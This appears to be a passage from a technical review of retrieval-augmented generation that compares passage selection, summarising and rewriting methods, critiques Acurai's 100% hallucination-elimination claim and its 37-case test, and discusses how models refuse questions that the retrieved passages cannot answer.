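| Reranking and dropping | The whole passage, or none of it | Scoring every passage | A passage that matters only in combination with another |
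| Sentence selection | "In a pilot of 12 users, it cut the average wait from 40 minutes to 25." | Scoring every sentence | What "it" refers to |
| Summarising | "The booking app cuts waits from 40 minutes to 25." | Writing a summary for each question | The pilot and its size |
| Statement splitting | "The Northside booking app cut the average wait from 40 minutes to 25." | Processing every document, and a larger index | The size of the pilot, which is now in a separate statement |
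| Note-taking | "This passage reports shorter waits in a small pilot at one clinic." | Writing a note on each passage for each question | The figures |
| Rewriting before storage | "Northside booking app, pilot of 12 users: average wait fell from 40 minutes to 25." | Processing every document, and again after each update | The projected saving, if the rewriter thought it unimportant |

### Choosing passages and sentences

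A reranker is a model that reads the question and a passage together and scores the passage's relevance. This is slower than comparing embeddings, so systems usually rerank only the first few dozen search results and keep the best few. *AttnComp* (Luo, Cao and Luo, 2025) varies the number of passages kept. It keeps the smallest set that together receives a chosen share of a model's attention, meaning the internal weights the model gives to different parts of its input.

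Dropping passages can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the questions. Tungsununtham and colleagues retrieved 30 passages for each question and used a reranker to keep the best 10. On the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, Gemma's accuracy rose from 77.4% to about 80%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the model has to combine several articles, accuracy fell from 29.1% to about 24%. The reranker scores each passage separately, so it probably dropped passages whose relevance becomes clear only after reading another one.

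Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages near the top of the list were more distracting after reranking than before. An irrelevant passage that the reranker ranks highly also tends to mislead the answering model.

Fewer unsupported claims can also come with fewer correct answers. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured both on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, with a small Qwen model writing the answers. When a reranker kept about a fifth of the text, the share of unsupported claims fell from 44% to 36%, but the accuracy score also fell, from 34% to 25%. On QASPER, which asks about research papers, reranking raised the share of unsupported claims from 53% to 59%. These percentages come from an automatic judge that may be too strict but applied the same standard throughout.

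Sentence selection cuts more finely. EffComp, the system that Tungsununtham and colleagues built, reranks the passages and then runs a small classifier that keeps or deletes each sentence. They first trained the classifier to keep sentences containing the answer. Then they rewarded it according to whether the answering model got the question right. If τ is the share of the text that remains and α is the weight on accuracy, the reward is

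α + (1 − α)(1 − τ) for a right answer, and −(1 − α)(1 − τ) for a wrong one.

Heavier cutting brings a larger reward when the answer is right and a larger penalty when it is wrong. The training data excluded questions that the model could answer without any passages, because those questions would have taught the classifier to delete everything.

With one reranker, EffComp kept 2% to 7% of the text. Gemma's accuracy rose slightly on HotpotQA (from 34.6% to 36.3%) and TriviaQA but fell on two other datasets, with the larger drop on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Average time per question fell from 1.84 to 0.90 seconds.

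A test with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, suggests that deleting sentences does little to improve accuracy. Using six passages from one retriever, the model got 43.4% of HotpotQA questions right with the full text and 43.0% after sentence selection. With a second retriever, accuracy fell from 40.8% to 39.3%. Accuracy rose to 47.0% with the first retriever and 44.0% with the second when each returned 30 passages and the reranker picked the best six before sentence selection. The improvement seems to come from choosing better passages, while sentence selection mainly shortens the prompt.

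The effect on faithfulness may also be small. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports that halving passage length by extraction raised faithfulness by only 0.01. *EnComp* (2026) reports that many selection methods lose evidence spread over several sentences.

### Summaries that contain the answer

A summary can combine facts from several passages and leave out the rest, but writing it takes a model time. In the EffComp tests, summarising with RECOMP and then answering took 3.55 seconds per question, about twice as long as answering from the full text. CompAct, which summarises in several rounds, took 17 seconds. RECOMP's summaries lowered Gemma's accuracy on HotpotQA from 34.6% to 27.9%, but raised accuracy from 24.9% to 27.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, which made poorer use of the full text.

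Li, Mao and colleagues built a rewriter called QREAM that restates the retrieved passages as background for the question. They showed an eight-billion-parameter model four unrelated questions, each with a model-written background text, so that it would copy the style but not the content. The model then rewrote each set of passages three times. For each training question, they discarded rewrites that did not lead to the right answer and chose the remaining one with the best combined score for answer quality and support in the original passages. They then trained a one-billion-parameter model on the chosen rewrites.

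With Llama-3-8B answering, average accuracy on four datasets rose from 40.6% to 45.6%, mostly because of gains on questions that require several articles. Each question took 0.18 seconds with the small rewriter, compared with 0.16 without rewriting and 2.41 with the larger rewriter. But according to GPT-4o, the original passages did not support 9.2% of the facts in the small rewriter's output and 13.8% of those in the larger one's. Training only on rewrites that led to right answers, without checking their facts, gave an unsupported rate of 13.5%, presumably because it also rewarded rewrites that led to right answers through invented facts.

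Li, Hua and colleagues studied why rewriting helps. In their experiments, about 80% of rewritten passages contained the exact answer. They masked the answer in some and an unrelated phrase of the same length in others. Masking the answer lowered F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer, by 28 to 64 points more than masking the other phrase. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from the answer appearing in the rewrite, and little from better-organised evidence.

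That conclusion goes a bit far. Removing the answer from the original passages would also make most questions hard to answer. Those passages already contained the evidence, so picking out the answer is a way of organising it. But the experiment does show that the rewriter often picks the answer and the second model largely copies it. If the rewriter picks the wrong answer, the second model may not have the evidence to correct it.

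The benefit of rewriting also depends on how good the answering model is. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the same rewriting method raised F1 on HotpotQA by 21 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 9 points for the 7-billion model and 1 point for the 72-billion model. On QASPER, it lowered the score of every model with 7 billion parameters or more. GLM-4.7, a stronger model, scored 73.7 on HotpotQA without rewriting and 72.1 with it. Much of the evidence for rewriting comes from small models, so it is a poor guide to how rewriting would affect today's best models.

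### Statements, notes and stored rewrites

Search systems usually store documents in chunks, and a chunk can begin in the middle of an explanation. Proposition-level retrieval avoids this by storing statements that make sense by themselves. A model writes each fact as its own sentence and replaces pronouns with what they refer to, for example changing "it" to "the Northside booking app". This makes facts easier to find and leaves fewer irrelevant words around them.

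If a passage is split too finely, a claim can be separated from a condition it depends on. "The app cut the average wait" and "the pilot had 12 users" are both true and self-contained, but a search may return the first without the second. A safer splitter would repeat the condition in every statement that depends on it, though this would make the statements longer and more repetitive. Reasons, exceptions and the order of events are harder to preserve. Acurai uses its own version of such statements, called Fully-Formatted Facts, which the next section covers.

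In note-taking, the model writes down what each passage contributes, or that it contributes nothing, and then answers with the original passages still in the prompt. A bad note therefore does less damage than a bad summary that replaces the text. But the model has to write a note on every passage, including useless ones. If it wrongly notes that a passage is irrelevant, it could also refuse a question it should have answered.

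Documents can be rewritten before they are stored, so users don't have to wait for the rewriting. The rewriter has the whole document at that stage, so it can attach a definition or condition from page 2 to a figure on page 16, which is impossible once search has returned only page 16. A person can also review the result before anyone relies on it.

The drawback is that the rewriter has to guess what people will ask. Li, Hua and colleagues tested a similar situation by hiding the question from their rewriters. On HotpotQA, the share of rewrites containing the answer fell from about 79% to between 50% and 54%, even though the rewrites were about four to five times as long. On QASPER, it fell from about 39% to between 20% and 24%. An error in a stored rewrite can also affect every later answer that uses it, and if the system has overwritten the original, nobody can check the rewrite against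 it.

### Errors that the rewriter adds

The main objection to rewriting passages is that the rewriter is also a language model, so it can make the same mistakes it is meant to prevent. If it turns "in a pilot of 12 users, the app cut the average wait" into "the app cuts waits", an answer that repeats the broader claim will pass a detector that checks it only against the rewritten text.

Tungsununtham and colleagues report a case in which RECOMP's summary introduced an error. In the source passages, the actor Ben Stein appeared in *The Mask*, a 1994 film directed by Charles Russell. The summary put him in *The Shadow*, a 1994 film directed by Russell Mulcahy, and the answering model then named Mulcahy as the director.

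Compressed text is not always fully supported by the original passages. To estimate how often this happens, one study had three language models compare the compressed text for 7,405 HotpotQA questions with the originals. On average, the models rated 53% of RECOMP's summaries and 34% of CompAct's as not fully supported. They also gave this rating to 25% of EffComp's extracts, which consist entirely of copied sentences. Some copied sentences may mislead out of context, but most of that 25% is probably judging error, so the figures for the summaries are probably too high as well. RECOMP still looks much worse than plain copying, and CompAct somewhat worse.

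Lost qualifiers need a separate test, because a judge looking for invented facts may accept a claim whose only fault is overconfidence. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase 397 one-sentence scientific findings. GPT-5.4-mini then rated whether the original or the paraphrase sounded more certain, without being told which was which. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of paraphrases changed the level of certainty. Across the scientific and medical tasks, most models raised it at least 1.5 times as often as they lowered it. In one radiology report, lung disease changed from a possible explanation for a finding to a definite one.

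These percentages include slight shifts, and human raters often disagreed about them, although GPT-5.4-mini matched the average human rating better than a typical rater did. In whole scientific abstracts, which are closer to what a RAG rewriter handles, 15% to 25% of the claims changed, mostly towards greater certainty. In whole radiology reports, only 2% to 5% changed.

Larger models have this problem too. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of single radiology sentences, about the same as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Repeated rewriting can make it worse. Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A system that rewrites documents before storage, summarises them for each question and then writes an answer rewrites them three times.

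Better instructions help a little. Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty of the original. The share of scientific paraphrases that changed the certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and the models no longer raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

Some hedges can be lost without harm. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that compression mainly removed conversational hedges and largely kept formal expressions of uncertainty. "Projected" is a formal hedge, so it might survive. But a count of hedging words would not reveal the loss of "in a pilot of 12 users", because that phrase is not a hedge.

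### Checking against the original

The natural response is to keep the original passages and check the answer against those. Mody shows how much the choice of text can matter. When the small Qwen model answered ASQA questions from RECOMP's summaries, an automatic judge found 17% of its claims unsupported by the summaries but 88% unsupported by the source text. With uncompressed passages, the figure was 44%, so summarising appeared to cut unsupported claims by more than half when the judge used the summaries, but to double them when it used the source text.

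RECOMP doesn't record which sentences a summary came from, so Mody had to search for them. A program took the ten source snippets closest in wording to the summary and kept only those that supported it individually. A summary that correctly combined two snippets could therefore fail, so the 88% doesn't measure how often the summaries were wrong. In one case, the answer and the summary both said that Virginia has 34 state parks, but the summary had no link back to the source. That figure may well be right, but a reader couldn't easily check it. No human reviewed the judgments, though a second automatic judge also found a large gap between the two checks when it scored the answers' citations.

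Copying sentences avoids the problem because each one can have an identifier for its source. With sentence selection, Mody's judge found 46% of claims unsupported whichever text it used. A summariser can also attach identifiers to its statements, but those identifiers may be wrong, so the detector has to open the source and check whether it supports the claim.

This need not cancel the savings. In Mody's tests, answering from selected sentences and then checking the cited sources used 389 input tokens per question (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 1,169 with full passages. These counts exclude the work of selecting the sentences.

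Another option is to correct the rewrite before the answering model sees it. Li, Hua and colleagues had a second model compare each rewrite with the sources and delete or reword anything the sources didn't support. With a Qwen2.5 answering model, the hallucination rate fell from 19.1% to 18.3%, but accuracy (F1) also fell, from 49.9 to 44.0. With a Qwen3.5 model, the hallucination rate rose from 14.9% to 15.8%, while F1 rose from 48.0 to 57.8. Another language model judged the hallucinations, so differences of about one point are weak evidence that correcting the rewrite changed how well the answers were supported.

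Even a correct link can lead to too little of the source text. Suppose the source describes the pilot in one sentence and says "it cut the average wait from 40 minutes to 25" in the next. If the detector is given only the second sentence, which doesn't show that the result came from a pilot, it will approve the claim that the app cuts waits. The detector needs the surrounding text too, although longer passages make unsupported additions harder to detect.

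## Acurai's claim to have prevented every hallucination

Wood and Forbes, the founders of a small company called Acurai, claim much more for rewriting than the uneven gains described so far. *100% Hallucination Elimination Using Acurai* (2024) describes their system, also called Acurai, which rewrites both the question and the passages before the model reads them. They tested it on RAGTruth, the human-labelled corpus, and report that no unsupported statements remained. They also argue that prevention is better than detection because users get accurate responses "instead of being informed that a response cannot be given".

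The March 2025 revision has a narrower title, *100% Elimination of Hallucinations on RAGTruth for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo*. Acurai (2024) was less careful in a press release, announcing "the complete elimination of hallucinations in large language models" although the test covered 37 answers.

Wood and Forbes use "accurate" and "faithful" interchangeably. If a carmaker's documents call its cars "the best", Wood and Forbes want its chatbot to repeat this, whether or not outsiders agree. Their claim is therefore about faithfulness, and an answer that repeats a false passage counts as accurate in their sense.

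### The noun-phrase theory

Wood and Forbes believe that language models organise what they learn around noun phrases, such as "calcium" or "chemical properties". If two noun phrases are similar in meaning but refer to different things, the model may treat them as the same thing. Wood and Forbes call this a noun-phrase collision and say that it causes all hallucinations. "Calcium" and "magnesium" collide because they have similar embeddings but are different metals, while "car" and "automobile" do not because they can refer to the same object.

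As evidence, they describe giving GPT-3.5 Turbo simple statements about calcium, including its colour, melting point and boiling point. When told to extract all facts about magnesium, the model listed calcium's properties as magnesium's. This fits the theory, but there is a simpler explanation. The quoted statements don't mention magnesium, yet the instruction implies that they contain facts about it. A model that tends not to reply "there are none" has only the calcium facts to use. One could separate the two explanations by asking for facts about something unlike calcium, such as bicycles. If the model still relabelled the calcium facts, similarity between the nouns would not be the cause.

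Wood and Forbes also cite research by OpenAI and Anthropic that found "features" inside language models, meaning patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts. Wood and Forbes equate these features with noun phrases. In a review of the paper, Magee (2025) objects that features could also form around other parts of speech, particularly verbs.

Some errors in RAGTruth do look like collisions, such as the ultrasound answer that mixed up two ranges of weeks. Others are harder to explain that way. In one example from Niu and colleagues, the data states that a restaurant doesn't take reservations, and the model wrote that it does. In another, a customer praised a bar's happy hour without giving its times, and the model wrote that it runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. The model reversed a yes-or-no value in the first and invented a detail in the second, and it is hard to name two noun phrases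 that it confused in either. Collisions plausibly cause some hallucinations, but there is little reason to think they cause all of them.

### How Acurai rewrites the input

Wood and Forbes explain the method with a RAGTruth question that had led a model to hallucinate: "What are the chemical and physical properties of calcium and magnesium?" They see two collisions here, one between the metals and one between the types of property.

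The system first splits the question, which covers two metals and two types of property, into four questions, such as "What are the physical properties of calcium?" A question about three metals and three types of property would become nine.

Next, the system rewrites the passages as what Wood and Forbes call Fully-Formatted Facts. On its website, in *100% Hallucination-Free AI*, the company defines one as a sentence with a single independent clause and noun phrases that a model can't misinterpret, such as "Calcium is a silver-grey metal." The system then matches the facts to the questions, so that the model receives only facts about calcium when it answers a question about calcium. Proposition-level retrieval also uses short, self-contained statements, but Acurai also requires that statements the model might confuse with each other be kept in separate prompts.

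Finally, the system replaces confusing names with placeholders and restores them in the answer. For example, a passage about the company Cruise LLC may also mention cruise control, so the system gives the company a different name while the model works. It does the same for citations, part numbers and the identifiers of medical papers in the PubMed database. Wood and Forbes cite a finding that ChatGPT got 93% of PubMed identifiers wrong. Placeholders are a sensible way to protect identifiers because software can copy a number exactly. However, the model may still attach a placeholder to the wrong statement.

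The method suits requests for lists of facts. It is less clear how the method would handle a question like "Which reacts faster with water, calcium or magnesium?" Comparing the metals requires facts about both in one prompt, which the rule forbids. The system could answer a separate question about each metal and leave the comparison to the user, but the two answers might not be comparable.

Outsiders can't rebuild the system from the paper. Wood and Forbes write that Acurai takes these steps "among others", and the company's website mentions additional steps without describing them. Wood and Forbes also don't explain how the software decides whether two similar phrases refer to the same thing. Embeddings alone can't settle this, because "calcium" is close to "magnesium", a different element, just as "car" is close to its synonym "automobile".

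### The 37 cases

Wood and Forbes took 37 cases in which RAGTruth's annotators had judged that GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 contradicted the passages it was given. They rewrote each question and its passages and sent them to the same model with the same randomness setting. They compared each new answer with the original passages, which is a stricter check than comparing it with the rewritten facts. They found no unsupported statements in the 37 answers, which they published so that others could check them.

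They give a 95% confidence interval of 91% to 100% for the success rate, using a method called the Wilson score interval. If p is the true success rate, p̂ the observed rate and n the number of cases, the interval contains every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n),

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here p̂ = 1, so squaring both sides gives

(1 − p)² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n.

Dividing by 1 − p and rearranging gives

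p ≥ n/(n + z²) = 37/(37 + 3.84) = 0.906.

The lower limit is therefore 91% after rounding. (The formula they print is slightly different and would give about 89%, but 91% is the correct Wilson figure.)

A method that worked 90% of the time would have only a 2% chance of 37 successes in a row, so the data are evidence against a rate that low. A method that worked 95% of the time would have a 15% chance, so that rate can't be ruled out. Wood and Forbes would have needed about 380 successes without a failure to raise the lower limit on the success rate to 99%.

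Wood and Forbes write that the interval applies to "the general population under the same conditions", and those conditions are narrow. The interval estimates how often Acurai would succeed on new cases like the 37, in which one of these two models had already contradicted three short and mostly relevant passages. The estimate holds only if the 37 are a random sample of such cases and the judgments are right.

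The interval does not estimate the share of all answers that would be faithful. RAGTruth's annotators marked nothing unsupported in 941 of the 989 answers (95.1%) that GPT-4 gave without Acurai. A reader who mistook the interval for a figure covering all answers might conclude that Acurai could make GPT-4 worse.

### What the test left out

Every case in the test was a past failure, and Wood and Forbes did not rerun the original questions and passages as a control. Since RAGTruth records only one answer from each model to each prompt, some of the 37 errors might have disappeared on a second try even without rewriting.

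The size of this effect depends on why the errors occurred. Annotators marked unsupported content in 6.2% of the two models' question-answering responses. If errors were pure chance and every question were equally risky, a plain rerun would give about 35 clean answers out of 37, and all 37 would be clean about one time in ten. If the same prompt always produced the same error, a rerun would give no clean answers. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, so we can't tell whether Acurai fixed all 37 errors or only a few that would have remained after a rerun.

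The sample also leaves out most of the two models' answers. The next table uses counts from Niu and colleagues for the question-answering task.

| Answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | Number | In Acurai's test |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted the passages, and Wood and Forbes retested them | 37 | Yes |
| Contained other text that annotators marked as unsupported | At least 86 | No |
| Contained nothing that annotators marked | 1,855 | No |

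The middle group matters because most unsupported statements in question answering are baseless additions, not contradictions. Wood and Forbes define a hallucination as any deviation from the passages and judged the new answers by that standard, but they chose only cases with contradictions, the errors their theory explains best. The test therefore shows little about whether Acurai would stop a model from making baseless additions, such as inventing the hours of a happy hour.

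The 1,855 unmarked answers matter even more. If rewriting fixed all 37 contradictions but introduced an error into more than 2% of the unmarked answers, it would cause more errors than it removed across these two groups. A 2% rate is plausible. In the mathematics test by Qi and colleagues, rewriting made about 6% of previously right answers wrong, although the task and the rewriter were very different.

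Wood and Forbes did not score completeness either. An answer passed if everything in it matched the passages, so it could omit most of what the user needed and still pass. Even a refusal would pass, and they do not report how many there were. Niu and colleagues found that longer answers tend to contain more unsupported stretches, so if Acurai's answers were shorter than the originals, some of the improvement may have come from including less.

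The two authors judged the answers themselves, knowing that their own system had produced them all. Even RAGTruth's independent annotators disagreed on about 8% of responses, equivalent to three out of 37. If stricter judges had failed three of Acurai's answers, the success rate would have been 92%, with an interval of roughly 79% to 97%.

The test also didn't include a detector, so it provides no evidence for the claim that preventing hallucinations is more effective than blocking them. That claim assumes that a detector can only withhold an answer, but a system can also use one to find and repair the faulty sentence.

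A better test would draw questions at random and run each several times, with and without rewriting. Annotators who didn't know which answers came from Acurai would then mark errors, omissions and refusals. Testing a third version of the system, with a detector and no rewriting, would show whether prevention gives users more accurate answers than detection does.

Such a test would still not show which part of Acurai works. The system narrows the questions, simplifies sentences and removes irrelevant facts, and any of these could help even if the noun-phrase theory were wrong. To test the theory, one could give the model equally short and simple facts but leave the similar noun phrases together.

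### Errors in the worked examples

The calcium example shows how a rewrite can change a fact. Calcium is a poor conductor in the source passages that Wood and Forbes reproduce, but just a conductor in the rewritten facts. An answer that repeats the rewritten fact changes the passage's claim about calcium without confusing calcium with magnesium or any other noun. This arguably meets Niu and colleagues' definition of a subtle conflict, which includes substituting terms that differ in implication or severity.

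Calcium is a fairly good conductor, so the rewritten fact is closer to the truth than the passage. The change may happen to help the user, but Wood and Forbes were testing faithfulness, and the rewriter had no way to detect the error it was correcting.

The rewritten facts also omit the statement that calcium tarnishes, so an answer written from them can't include it. The facts supplied with the question about chemical properties include some physical ones. Since Wood and Forbes list chemical and physical properties as a colliding pair, their example breaks the rule it is supposed to illustrate.

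Another example, from the paper's appendix, concerns the benefits of putting ice on the neck. GPT-4's original answer was that ice "has been suggested" to improve digestion and sleep, ease thyroid problems, and reduce the risks of lung and cardiovascular disease, and that it could "potentially" improve mood. Acurai's answer opens with what an ice cube at the base of the skull "can" do. "Has been suggested" means that somebody has proposed these benefits, while "can" presents an effect as real. If a passage merely reports a suggestion, an answer that drops the attribution is not faithful to it.

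Wood and Forbes count any deviation from the passages as a hallucination, but give no further rule for judging changes of this sort. In an audit of answers about heart disease, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) explicitly counts it as a hallucination when a treatment that "should be considered" becomes one that "is recommended". Both versions can contain the same noun phrases, so a system designed to keep nouns apart has no obvious protection against this error. The single-clause format may encourage it, because hedges and conditions are often in a separate clause.

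### Defects in RAGTruth

Wood and Forbes had found defects in RAGTruth, so they ignored the annotators' notes when judging Acurai's answers. One passage, about reheating chicken, jumps from step 1 to "tep 4". Another, about the minimum wage, begins "No state minimum wage law" and later mentions 29 states with a minimum above the federal one. Wood and Forbes consider this contradictory, though the opening words may refer to a single state.

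A damaged or contradictory passage makes a good answer harder to write, but it is not a good reason to ignore the annotators, who can still check whether an answer agrees with the passage. The reported labelling error is more relevant. A source dated the industrial revolution from the late 1700s to the early 1900s, and a model wrote "late 18th and early 20th century". An annotator marked this as an evident conflict, although the dates are the same.

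They are right about that label, but this weakens their own test, because they chose the 37 cases using the same annotators' labels. They describe every original answer in their sample as a hallucination. If any of those labels is wrong, Acurai gets credit for removing an error that never existed.

### Stated limits, reviews and follow-up

Wood and Forbes acknowledge that they tested only OpenAI's models and only three passages per question, almost all of them relevant, whereas some systems send hundreds. They also restrict their claim to systems that supply factually correct passages. They describe RAGTruth's passages as correct, which seems inconsistent with their complaint that some contain wrong information.

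Rewriting also makes answers slower and more expensive. Wood and Forbes suggest using a cheaper model and converting documents into Fully-Formatted Facts before storage. But only part of the conversion can happen in advance, because which facts appear together depends on the user's question.

Three reviews posted on the open publishing site Qeios in early 2025 are mostly favourable. Gandolfi (2025), reviewing the first version, calls Acurai a significant step forward. He asks for a narrower title because the method does not address errors such as those in calculation, translation and computer code. He also finds it unclear how people would use the system in practice. Anghelescu (2025) finds the case convincing but asks how the authors define a hallucination and resolve ambiguous cases. He also wants figures for cost and delay, and examples from more fields.

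Magee calls the results impressive and the title misleading. He also points out that models differ in how closely they follow the supplied text. Given a passage stating that 2 + 2 = 5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered "5", while Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 answered "4". A clearer passage would not make Claude more faithful to the text, because unclear wording was presumably not the reason it answered "4". Success with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may therefore not carry over to models that are more likely to contradict their sources.

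The three reviews are a weak check on the main result. None of the reviewers asks for a control or questions the use of only past failures. Anghelescu says the confidence interval adds statistical credibility, and he seems to have mistaken the heading "RAGTruth Dataset Caveats" for the name of a dataset built for the test.

In an undated press release, Acurai said it was validating the system on three more datasets: HaluEval QA, TruthfulQA and PopQA. It invited developers to send in their own examples of hallucinations for the system to correct. Its website gave summer 2025 as the target for a production-ready service. As of December 2026, the company does not appear to have published results for any of the three datasets, and no outside group appears to have replicated the original test.

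## What models do when the passages do not contain the answer

Rewriting can make a fact easier to find or read, but it can't supply one that the document collection lacks. The system should refuse to answer when the fact is missing. Recognising such cases is hard because a search nearly always returns something, usually on the right topic.

Engineers can run a classifier over the passages to look for gaps, or they can instruct or train the answering model to refuse when evidence is missing. Each method prevents some wrong answers but can also cause false refusals.

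### Sufficient context

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) investigated whether RAG systems fail because the passages are poor or because models misuse good ones. They call a context sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a place.

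The definition does not depend on the true answer, so a live system can apply it, but a passage with a wrong answer can also count as sufficient. The definition is stricter about ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

Their classifier is Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with instructions and one worked example. It matched human labels on 93.0% of 115 question-and-passage pairs. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 96%. Searching the passages for the reference answer matched 80.9% of the labels, but a live system has no reference answer.

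The next table shows, as percentages, how five models answered the same 115 questions. People judged the passages sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52, so each question accounts for nearly two percentage points.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Refused | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
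| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Every model refused to answer at least half of the questions with insufficient passages, but answered 15% to 40% of them incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest mistakes when the passages were sufficient, but the second most when they were not.

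Refusing to answer whenever the classifier finds the passages insufficient would discard many right answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got between 33% and 61% of such questions right on three larger benchmarks. Some of these right answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and some came from what the model had learned in training. Others combined one fact from the passages with another from training, or the classifier had wrongly judged the passages insufficient.

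Joren and colleagues therefore combine the classifier's label s (1 for sufficient, 0 for insufficient) with the model's own estimate c of the probability that its answer is right. They use logistic regression, which turns several signals into one probability:

P(wrong) = 1/(1 + e^−(b + w₁s + w₂c)).

Training sets the weights b, w₁ and w₂. The operator chooses a limit, and the system refuses to answer if P(wrong) is above it. Raising the limit makes the system answer more questions but also give more wrong answers.

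They compared this method with using the model's confidence alone at the same coverage, so a lower error rate means more correct answers, not just fewer answers. On HotpotQA, adding the label raised accuracy on answered questions by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. For Gemma, the gain exceeded 10% when the system answered only the questions it was most confident about. On MuSiQue, a harder benchmark where Gemma answered 18.4% of questions correctly, the regression gave the label no weight and accuracy did not improve.

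### DeclineCraft

Joren and colleagues also report that models refuse less often when they have passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. The researchers suggest that any context makes a model more confident, but refusals should also fall when retrieval makes more questions answerable. Testing whether retrieval weakens a model's ability to refuse correctly requires questions that neither the passages nor the model's memory can answer.

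*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, October 2026) builds such a test from a wiki about the video game Minecraft, whose developers keep adding new items. The retriever can search only the 2,642 pages that existed on 31 March 2025. The 700 answerable questions are based on those pages, and the 300 unanswerable ones on pages created later. One unanswerable question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the older pages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour.

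One language model wrote the questions, and another checked that the old pages did not answer the unanswerable ones. Thakur and colleagues then reviewed the unanswerable questions by hand and replaced 21 that were malformed. To check whether models had seen the new pages in training, they asked the unanswerable questions without any passages. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%. Its training data ends before any of the new pages existed, so it must have guessed from older rules of the game.

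The study covered 27 models. Thirteen of them can run with or without "thinking" (reasoning at length before answering), and counting each mode separately gives 40 configurations. To limit costs, the study used mostly small and mid-sized models, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. The next table gives averages over the 40 configurations. Its second row covers replies that deny the question's premise, and its third row covers the remaining replies.

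| | No passages | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: correct refusals | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: premise denials | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: attempted answers | about 50% | about 30% | about 36% |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

Searching once significantly increased correct refusals in 38 of the 40 configurations and significantly reduced them in none. In 33 configurations, the models also attempted more of the answerable questions. So retrieval made the models better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, at least on this test.

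Further searches undid part of this. In the third condition, the model could request up to two more rounds of retrieval if it judged the passages insufficient. Correct refusals fell significantly in 30 configurations and rose significantly in none, while accuracy barely changed. Across the 1,000 questions, that is about six more right answers and 30 fewer correct refusals. This trade-off depends on how many questions are unanswerable. If only 5% were unanswerable, the same rates would give about eight more right answers and five fewer correct refusals per 1,000 questions.

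One question was about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly refused to answer. After more searching, it found a page on the Magma Cube, answered that the Magma Cube was sometimes called a Sulfur Cube, and listed three sizes.

The study does not establish why further searches do harm. Part of the reason may be that more passages give the model more chances to find a misleading one. Among 11 models, raising the number of passages in a single search from five to ten cut correct refusals from 56.8% to 51.7%, and multiple searches cut them to 44.9%. The prompt for multiple searches also has the model judge whether it has enough information to answer, which may encourage it to answer.

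### Better search, fewer correct refusals

Thakur and colleagues also compared six search methods, using 12 models and one round of retrieval. The default method combined keywords with embeddings. In the methods that rewrote questions, a model turned each question into three short search queries, which the retriever used alongside the original. The next table gives averages over the 12 models.

| Search method | Correct refusals | Accuracy on answerable questions |
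|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 59.4% | 65.7% |
| Embeddings only | 52.2% | 70.6% |
| Default (both) | 54.7% | 70.1% |
| Default with rewriting | 52.5% | 69.4% |
| Default with reranking | 52.5% | 71.5% |
| Default with rewriting and reranking | 49.8% | 71.4% |

Adding both rewriting and reranking lowered correct refusals for all 12 models, by 0.7 to 9 percentage points. On average, correct refusals fell by 4.9 points and accuracy rose by 1.3. Rewriting alone lowered correct refusals for nine models, raised them for two and left one unchanged. It also slightly lowered average accuracy, so the gain came from reranking.

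These effects are uncertain. Only 3 of the 60 single-model comparisons with the default were statistically significant. The effects had the same direction in all 12 models, but the models answered the same questions using the same passages, so they are not 12 independent tests. The direction is probably real for this benchmark, but the size could easily differ elsewhere.

The answering model still saw the user's own wording, so the passages are the more likely cause. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages are especially distracting when a reranker places them near the top, and an unanswerable question has only irrelevant passages. Better search may therefore find text that looks more like an answer.

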